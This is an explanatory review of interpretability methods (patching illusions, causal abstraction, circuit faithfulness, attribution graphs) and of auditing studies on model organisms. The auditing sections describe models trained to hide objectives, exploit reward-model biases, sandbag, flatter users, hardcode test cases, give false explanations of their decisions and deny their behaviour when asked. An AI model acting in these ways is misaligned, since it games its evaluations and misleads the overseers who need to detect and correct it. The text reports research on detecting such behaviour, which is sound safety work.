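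Descriptions can be useful without being complete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their labels, the passages that activated them most and their effects on the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

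Other researchers have questioned how much this changes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said Cammarata's work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

A more specific objection is that the choice of text determines how interpretable a neuron looks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what Goodfire's text collection contains and proposes harder material: patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to break the model's safeguards. Safety researchers care most about how models behave on unusual inputs like these, and a label based on ordinary web text may not hold for those inputs. Bolukbasi and colleagues'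 work on BERT's neuron 221 shows that labels can change even between ordinary collections. However, they studied entries of an output vector, while Goodfire studies units inside feed-forward layers, so their result doesn't necessarily apply to Goodfire's labels.

Some evidence suggests that narrow text makes neurons look more selective than they are in newer models too. Goodfire's model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, so each group processes only part of the text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined two other models of this type, where the neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens their router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead, so much of the apparent selectivity in those two models came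 from the sorting. The check has not yet covered Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on which token it is.

inneratom-ai also tested Goodfire's finding that a model can do without most of its neurons on any one token. Tigges and colleagues had removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the routed groups, and the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Across 23 open models held to the same rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a correct label, a person would have a great many labels to read for a single token. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure, which so far rests on Goodfire's own audits.

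## Interventions and circuits that show an effect the model does not use

A label can describe exactly when a neuron is active even if the network never uses that neuron for a given task. To find out what a network uses, researchers intervene by changing an activation and observing the output.

A probe might predict refusal from a layer's activations only because an earlier layer detects something else, such as rude wording, that affects both the activations and the refusal. If a researcher sets the activations directly, nothing earlier changes, so any change in the refusal rate must come from the edit. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, this shows that editing the layer changes refusal on the tested prompts, but not that the model normally refuses through this mechanism or that the result will hold for new attempts to break its safeguards.

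### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole activation, because they expect a feature to occupy only one direction. For a direction v of length one, the patched state is

h′ = h_base + (v · (h_source − h_base)) v

This replaces the component of the base state along v with that of the source state, and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone.

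*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can mislead, using a network small enough to check by hand. Its hidden state is h = (x, 0, x) and its output is y = 2·h₂ + h₃, so the output always equals the input. The signal travels through h₃, because the output does not depend on h₁ and h₂ is always zero.

With x = 1 as the base and x = 3 as the source, we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two states differ by (2, 0, 2), whose component along v has length √2. The patch therefore adds √2 · v = (1, 1, 0) to the base state (1, 0, 1), which gives (2, 1, 1). The output is 2·1 + 1 = 3, the same as the source's output.

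| What the researcher copies from the x = 3 run | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| The whole state | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

Copying h₁ or h₂ alone does not change the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected, because it varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and h₂ dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies. The diagonal direction combines the two. The difference in h₁ determines the size of the patch, and half of the resulting change to the state is in h₂, which affects the output. No input produces the state (2, 1, 1). Someone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that this direction carries x.

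Language models can contain many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small (2019), each feed-forward layer computes 3,072 hidden values and then compresses them into a vector of 768 values, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the hidden values have no effect on the layer's output.

### The name-identification experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to someone. The next word should be "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. Wang and colleagues had earlier identified by hand the parts of the model that produce this behaviour. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups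 of heads, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction for the position signal using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. Their main measure is the logit difference, the logarithm of the ratio between the right name's probability and the wrong name's. It averages about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. A 100% reduction makes the two names equally likely, and a negative reduction means that the patch strengthened the right answer.

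| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of feed-forward layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole activation after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in that activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
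| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the learned direction in the feed-forward layer nearly halved the logit difference, but patching the entire layer, which contains that direction, slightly helped the model. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the whole activation, by contrast, hardly depended on a disconnected part. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive.

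Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. As a null control, they replaced the layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A successful patch therefore didn't require anything the layer had learned. They expect similar directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between two components exchanging a signal.

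They concede that the layer might instead contain two directions that both carry the position signal but normally cancel out, and that the patch might have separated them. They consider this less likely because the same directions appear with random weights and because nearly every layer along such a path would need to contain a cancelling pair.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information.

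Their main technical objection is that the test for disconnected parts also rejects h₃, which both sides agree really carries the signal in the small network. The part of h₃'s direction that reaches the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part raises the output only from 1 to 1.4, a fifth of the full effect.

This objection depends on scaling. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length one and patch along it. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but the rescaled patch gives the state (1, 0.8, 1.4) and an output of exactly 3. The diagonal direction also gives 3 after the same treatment, because only one direction reaches the output in a network with a single output. The test therefore cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in the small network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 independent directions reach the layer's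 output and the test gave very different results for the two learned directions.

Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% of flipped predictions as a failure to find anything. A percentage reduction in the logit difference can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by half but the model behaves the same. But in this experiment, a 46.7% reduction from the average logit difference lowers the odds of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since several components usually share a signal and three with this much influence would change the answer.

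A second experiment provides weaker evidence. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in a larger GPT-2 that made it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and the effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. They think this helps explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer.

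### Comparing a learned direction with the whole state

The −8% in the table doesn't depend on what the effect is called. Copying the whole layer involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on from that place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) makes this comparison systematically.

They explain why a part can exceed the whole with an approximation that holds for small changes. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the direction in which the output rises fastest. Patching along a direction d of length one changes the output by

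e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and patching only the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching the direction halfway between Δ and the new w still changes the output by 0.5. This is the dormant pathway again, since the input changes one coordinate and the output depends only on the other.

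When every example contrasts the same two answers, the largest possible effect of one direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is about

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and the average Δ. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last state before the output, which allows one direction to have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole.

Whether a method finds such a direction depends on its training objective. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the direction makes the source's answer more probable. At the last state, patching everything has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. The median effect of these directions there was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on which of 14 models they came from. Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same directions but trained them to match the effect of replacing the input,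 and the results were typically within 3% of it. Such training should produce a close match, but because the model and starting directions were the same, only the objective can explain the difference.

In six small models, patching the cross-entropy directions had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, patching the learned direction had a significant positive effect even though patching the whole state did not, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input, but about one in ten exceeded 43%.

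Much of the excess came through attention. A learned direction can make a later head attend to a patched word it would otherwise ignore. Holding all later attention patterns fixed removed 58% of the total excess but left the whole-state patches with 90% of their total effect.

The excess also affects published rankings. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. The ranking therefore partly rewards DAS for seeking large effects. A sentiment direction published in 2024 scored 109.8% at a site where patching the whole state gives exactly 100%. A repeat gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so this excess may not be real.

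Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned effect. If the learned effect is larger, they would attribute the difference to the training objective. If the whole state has no effect at a site, they would not take a learned effect there as evidence that the network uses the site. The comparison needs only a few extra runs per example.

But it tests only the size of an effect, not whether the direction is right. In the small network above, patching the diagonal direction and patching the whole state both give 3, so the misleading patch passes. In GPT-2, patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). The other evidence for that direction still counts, but the extra 17 points do not add to it.

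### Components that compensate for each other

Removing or patching a component can also leave the output unchanged even though the network uses that component. In the earlier toy network, either node A or node B can switch the output on, so setting one of them to zero changes nothing while the other is still on. The output changes only when both are removed, so a researcher who tested one node at a time would conclude that neither matters.

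*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. In language models, the second pathway may stay idle until someone removes the first, which researchers have named the hydra effect. GPT-2's name-identification circuit has backup heads that do much the same job as the main name-copying heads. (An effect can also be invisible because the output is already at a ceiling, as with Llama's refusals.)

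A component can also show no effect for the opposite reason, which is that it works only together with others. Wu and colleagues found that patching a direction learned on any single attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 changed about 0% of predictions in the intended way. Patching a direction learned on the combined output of the heads changed about 48%. The two most important heads together changed less than 20%.

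Intervening on several components at once can remedy both problems, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Tanyel and Ayvaz test some combinations by patching each site both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, then using the larger effect. They would still miss an effect that requires three parts.

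### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Redundancy also allows several circuits to reproduce the same behaviour. To count them, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained networks small enough for them to test every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

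The study used the two usual strategies for explaining a network. One first finds a circuit that gives the same outputs as the network, then works out what each neuron in it represents. An exhaustive search found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR without error. An interpretation of a circuit assigns logical values to its neurons' activations, and it is consistent if each step of the logic matches the corresponding step in the network. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

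The other strategy begins with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that implements it. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether either input is 1 and rules out the case where both are, while another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". To test a match, researchers set an intermediate value of the algorithm to what it would be for another input, make the corresponding change in the network, and see whether the outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which they do. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, but each reached 100% accuracy in several places in the network, which gave 159 more explanations.

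These figures shouldn't be applied directly to language models. A network with six hidden neurons gives researchers few intermediate values for telling explanations apart, and many of the 45,543 explanations may differ only in details. But all of them met the standards that researchers apply to larger networks, where nobody can list the alternatives. A researcher who found only one of the 85 circuits would have seen a perfect score, with nothing to indicate that the other 84 existed.

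Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that works may satisfy someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but understanding how the network computes XOR requires further criteria or several kinds of evidence that agree.

### Algorithms that fit random networks

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The algorithm's variables rarely correspond to particular neurons in a language model, so researchers learn a reversible map from the hidden state to new coordinates and use one group of coordinates to represent a variable. They swap that group's values between two inputs, convert back, and let the network finish its run. If the outputs match the algorithm's under the same swap often enough, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the map is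 linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network matches almost any algorithm if there is no limit on the map between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's variables. Their main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that some hidden state leads to each possible output. The first assumption means that the hidden state still identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can calculate the value of any variable in the algorithm. The second means that the map can convert the result back into a hidden state that gives the required answer, which makes the match perfect even though the map has done the computation.

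Their experiments on the name-identification task confirm this. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, and also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

Restricting the map makes a match meaningful again, because a simple map cannot compute the algorithm on its own. Researchers usually restrict it to linear maps, which the proof doesn't cover. This restriction assumes that the network stores the relevant variables linearly, but there is evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. A linear map would miss those concepts, and a more flexible map might produce a false match. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be, but they found that models needed simpler maps for a perfect match as training progressed. Comparing the map complexity needed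 for a trained network with that needed for a random one therefore gives information that a perfect score alone does not.

A linear map can still mislead. Makelov and colleagues found that a learned direction, the simplest kind of linear map, worked in a layer with random weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest also requiring that the network itself produce the effect at that site, but nobody has yet added this condition to the theory of causal abstraction.

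### Faithfulness scores that prefer the worse circuit

When several circuits are available, researchers usually choose the one with the best faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this picks the better circuit.

To score a circuit, they ran the model while replacing the signals on every connection outside the circuit with zeros, averages, or signals from another prompt (resampling). Faithfulness measured how close the resulting probabilities were to the intact model's on 100 prompts. For most tasks, they defined the better circuit as the one that gave the intact model's answer more often on 100 new prompts, always using resampling. They compared only circuits of equal size because a larger circuit could score better just by keeping more of the model.

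Geng and colleagues used four automatic search methods to find circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models, including name identification. With resampling for both measurements, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The search methods are not the only cause, because the same error occurred in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs when the circuits were made by swapping components in and out of published ones.

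Under resampling, the median loss from choosing the wrong edited circuit was one percentage point. Each of the 100 test prompts was run with signals from three other prompts, so one point is about three answers in 300, and many of the wrong choices may be near ties or noise. Still, 333 of the 2,879 wrong choices led to losses of at least five points.

Replacing signals with zeros had a much greater effect. In a task where the model completes a range of years with a later year, this raised the rate of wrong choices from 4.4% to 53.4%, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Part of this increase comes from the design, because the new prompts always used resampling and a circuit can perform better under one kind of replacement than another. For the same reason, calling a circuit "better" here means only that it performs better under resampling, not that it is closer to the model's real mechanism.

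Geng and colleagues think that the replaced signals disturb the components that remain in the circuit. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts, then restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some could have worked by chance, but they counted a restoration only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. A circuit's score can therefore depend heavily on a few signals that the circuit leaves out.

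Switching to another faithfulness formula doesn't solve the problem, since three common formulas often all rated the worse circuit as more faithful. Scoring each circuit with several kinds of replacement would at least show when the choice of circuit depends on the intervention.

### Error terms in attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a model reached its answer to one prompt. Researchers first train transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the transcoder features active on the prompt, and the possible outputs. Its connections show how strongly each node influences the next.

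Transcoders are imperfect, so the graph also contains error nodes, which add the difference between each transcoder's output and the real layer's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that with these nodes included, the combined model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features explain anything, because the error nodes would produce it even if the transcoders were useless. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) suggests also using error nodes to account for pathways left out of a graph.

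Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence passes through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input to the output that passes through features instead. Completeness is the share of influence entering each node that comes from explained sources, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies stricter versions that count only features sorted into named groups, so scores are comparable only if they use the same definition.

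*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, reports typical values of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. Its example graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' has a replacement score of 0.77, so 23% of the influence passes through at least one uninterpretable error node. Completeness is usually higher because it is measured one step at a time. If 95% of the influence at each step came from features, about 81% would have avoided error nodes after four steps (0.95⁴).

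A low score indicates that the features miss much of what happened, but a high score does not rule out several other failures. Neither figure tests whether the features' labels are right. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, the calculation also holds attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt, so the graph can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to a particular word. If attention decides the answer, the graph can have an excellent score and still omit the decisive step.

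Readers also usually see only part of the graph. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the connections that account for 95% of the effect between nodes. A score calculated before this pruning applies to a more complete graph than the one shown.

Researchers can test a graph by changing the features it identifies in the original model and checking whether the output responds as predicted. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares such changes with a null control, which alters the same number of features in the same layers but outside the named groups. This guards against mistaking general disruption for a specific effect. It doesn't rule out a second pathway that would have produced the same answer, or show which of several graphs that fit is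 the right one. The right graph is easier to identify when researchers have built the model's rule into it themselves.

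## Planting a known behaviour in a model and looking for it

Researchers can build a rule or habit into a model by training it on suitable examples. They then give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what it learned, and compare the investigator's answer with what they trained into it. Such a model is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. The synthetic activations used to test SAEs also come with a known answer, but a model organism's known answer is about the behaviour of a whole working model.

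Planting a known behaviour in a model provides a positive control for an entire investigation. To find out what a tool contributes, researchers compare how often investigators find the behaviour with it and without it. If they find it 60% of the time with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and 60% of the time just by chatting with the model, the SAE added nothing, even if its output looked convincing.

### Spurious cues in image classifiers

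Image classifiers sometimes rely on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. One model for detecting hip fractures, for example, relied on the type of scanner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such cues. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays by age group and pasted a hospital tag, "MGH", onto every training image from before puberty. In other versions the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and dog photographs.

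The test of whether a network relied on its cue was to add the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had placed in another category, then count how often the prediction switched to the cue's category. A network counted as cue-reliant if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and category.

A correct heat map for the cue-reliant network should highlight only the tag. On tagged hand X-rays, the network's maps from three gradient methods had an SSIM similarity of 0.65 to 0.67 with this ideal map, and its Guided BackProp maps scored 0.81. But maps for the normal network, which ignored the tag, also resembled the ideal, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61. Guided BackProp again scored highest. The tag has sharp edges, and Guided BackProp produced much the same edges with random weights as with trained ones.

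These comparisons assume that the user has tagged images to look at. Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at ordinary images, where no map can point to it. On those images, the gradient methods' maps from the two networks did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. This difference is a weak warning, since two normal networks trained separately would also give somewhat different maps. With the blurred background, the methods performed poorly even when the cue was in the image.

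Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a user-defined concept affects a prediction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes without false alarms, but only when the user thought to test for them, and it missed the blur.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants who had received no warning about cues gave the cue-reliant network a median of 3, the middle of the scale, with every type of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations made them a little more cautious, but people who saw a ranking of influential training images also gave the normal network a 3. Only participants who had received a warning and used TCAV gave the cue-reliant network a lower median, 2.

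*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a measure that can be compared across types of explanation, and reports that explanations often contain information about a planted cue in a form that people cannot see. The same problem recurs with language models.

### Auditing games

Language models can learn more elaborate behaviours and learn to conceal them. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams of people examined a model that was concealing an objective. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model had learned to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters, and to hide that it did so. Three of the four teams found the objective, using techniques that included SAEs.

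The game showed that investigators can find a concealed objective. With four teams, it could not show how much any one tool helped, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later set two of its own teams against each other to test ten detection methods. One team built models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform in tests, and the other had to identify them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough.

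AuditBench makes the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model always flatters the user, one has a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Some learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model had it. Many models then readily described their behaviour when asked, so a further round of training taught them not to. The milder form of this training had them imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stricter form also penalised revealing answers. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of concealing it gives four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

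The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. None of them reads activations. They use a second model to write many varied prompts, run them on the model being tested, and return the replies. One of these tools makes the tested model write the user's next message instead of a reply. With this tool, the model that flatters Anthropic researchers tended to invent users who worked at Anthropic, which exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with milder concealment. No tool that works on the model's internals helped with that behaviour.

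Five of the tools used the model's internals: SAEs, activation oracles, two forms of steering (adding a direction to the activations while the model writes), and the logit lens, which translates an activation from a middle layer directly into the words it would predict. Their average effect depended on how the model was trained. With the milder concealment, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but left it at about 34% for models trained on conversations. With the stricter concealment, success fell by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

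SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped much more in some individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. Chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs, and adding an SAE, which showed latents for AI governance, raised that to 8. Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles exposed the behaviour in 14 runs, and two of the prompt-writing tools each exposed it in 15.

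Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles. Investigators also often left good tools unused, and never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

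AuditBench counts an audit as successful if any of ten guesses is right and doesn't penalise wrong ones, so it measures missed discoveries but not false ones. In a real audit, nobody would know which of the ten guesses was right. False leads can also make an investigator less likely to find the real behaviour. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to misalignment they didn't have, the investigator followed these admissions, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

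### Separating the tool from good questions

A tool may also get credit despite contributing little, if the investigator succeeds because the model answers a direct question truthfully. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and in April they released a benchmark that controls for it.

Each Pando model makes yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields. One set of models decides whether to buy a car, given facts such as its colour and horsepower. Another decides whether to violate a safety policy, given facts such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on. Each model's hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. For example, the tree might give "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

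The models also differ in how they explain their decisions. Some learned to give the true reason after each decision, some received no training in explanation, and some learned to cite fields that the rule doesn't use. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma-2-2B for each combination of three kinds of decision, four rule sizes and these three treatments, 720 models in total.

Every investigator sees the model's decisions on the same ten random inputs and must predict its decisions on 90 others. One language model infers a rule from the ten examples, with or without a tool's output on them, and another applies the rule to the other 90. One investigator gets no tool but sees how the model continues after "yes, because" or "no, because", to measure what questioning alone reveals.

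The reasoning behind this design can be stated exactly. Let D be the ten examples, V the explanation obtained from the model, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that adding W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I is the information that W adds about Y for someone who already has the rest, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the explanation already gives the complete rule, I is zero and no tool can help. If I is 0.005, the gain cannot exceed 5 percentage points.

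The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
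| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among matching decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models' explanations of their behaviour were true, asking for them worked better than any tool. When explanations were absent or false, gradient attribution and a related method, relevance patching, added about 3 to 5 points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Larger rules were harder than the averages suggest. When explanations were absent and the rules used four fields, every method in the table scored between 57% and 61%, little better than always giving the more common answer.

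The last row shows the results of a simple program that takes a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples. It does about as well as gradient attribution without using the model's internals, and with false explanations it nearly matches relevance patching. The program has an advantage because it is limited to trees and the rule is a tree. But an investigator could have achieved part of the gain credited to gradients by reasoning better about the examples alone.

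The evidence for gradients is stronger when the task is to identify which fields the rule uses. In models without explanations, investigators with relevance patching had an F1 of 78.4% for naming the fields, compared with 68.0% for the voting program and 61.6% for investigators with only the examples. Knowing the fields doesn't always lead to correct predictions, because the investigator also needs the thresholds.

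To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores each tool gave the fields in 80 of the car-buying models. After allowing for a field's identity and value, whether the rule used the field explained 55.5% of the variance in relevance patching's scores, 19.0% in gradient attribution's, and at most 2.3% in the SAE and logit lens scores. A field's identity explained 46.8% of the variance in the logit lens scores, so a field such as colour could score high whether or not the rule used it. The output looked like a list of important fields but mostly reflected how the model represents the words in the input.

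To test whether better tuning would help these tools, Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try to improve the investigator for about 25 hours. The agent tested 78 variants, including some with SAE features and attention weights. The investigator ended one to two points above relevance patching, which is within the margin of error.

Zhong and colleagues regard Pando as an easy case because the fields are labelled and the rules are short. Tools that fail there are therefore unlikely to work in a real audit. This inference holds only if the trained models are otherwise like the ones people want to audit.

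### Dependence on the training method

A model organism usually gets its planted behaviour from a short extra round of training on narrow data, whereas a deployed model acquires its behaviours over all of its training. The narrow training can leave obvious traces. In work separate from their crosscoder study, Minder and colleagues averaged the difference between an organism's activations and the original model's. Amplifying that difference while the organism generated text often exposed the planted behaviour.

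In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much detection depends on the training method. In July they released 61 organisms built from two models, OLMo2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The planted behaviours are harmless: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts.

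Szablewski and colleagues trained each behaviour in seven ways. Six were extra rounds of training on example conversations, on documents, or on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, each with and without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, repeated the preference stage of OLMo's original training with part of its data changed to favour the behaviour.

A model that shows a behaviour more often may be easier to catch for that reason alone. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until the versions of each behaviour appeared at similar rates on relevant prompts, nearly all within six percentage points of the realistic version. They also checked that an investigator who read only the models' replies to unrelated prompts could rarely guess the behaviour. They excluded a few models that failed this check from the main comparison.

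Detection rates still differed widely. With activation oracles, the investigator identified the right behaviour 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% for the realistic versions. With steering, the realistic version also ranked lowest or second lowest in nearly every comparison.

Detection fell further when Szablewski and colleagues used distillation, training a fresh model from the other family to imitate each organism's replies. This produced 96 more models, matched in how often they showed the behaviour. Activation oracles succeeded on 16.3% of these, and on only 5.6% of those that had imitated an organism trained on preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that organisms are easy to read partly because their training texts have an unnatural style, and that a model imitating only ordinary replies picks up the behaviour without the style. They did not test this explanation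 directly.

Few of the other patterns were consistent. Mixing in unrelated text, a common recommendation for making organisms more realistic, clearly lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons on OLMo, clearly raised it in two, and made little difference in four. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training method was hardest to detect, and so did changing the source of the training data. Reshuffling the order of the data changed little, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the inconsistency. But this test used only the cake facts, which the tools rarely detected anyway.

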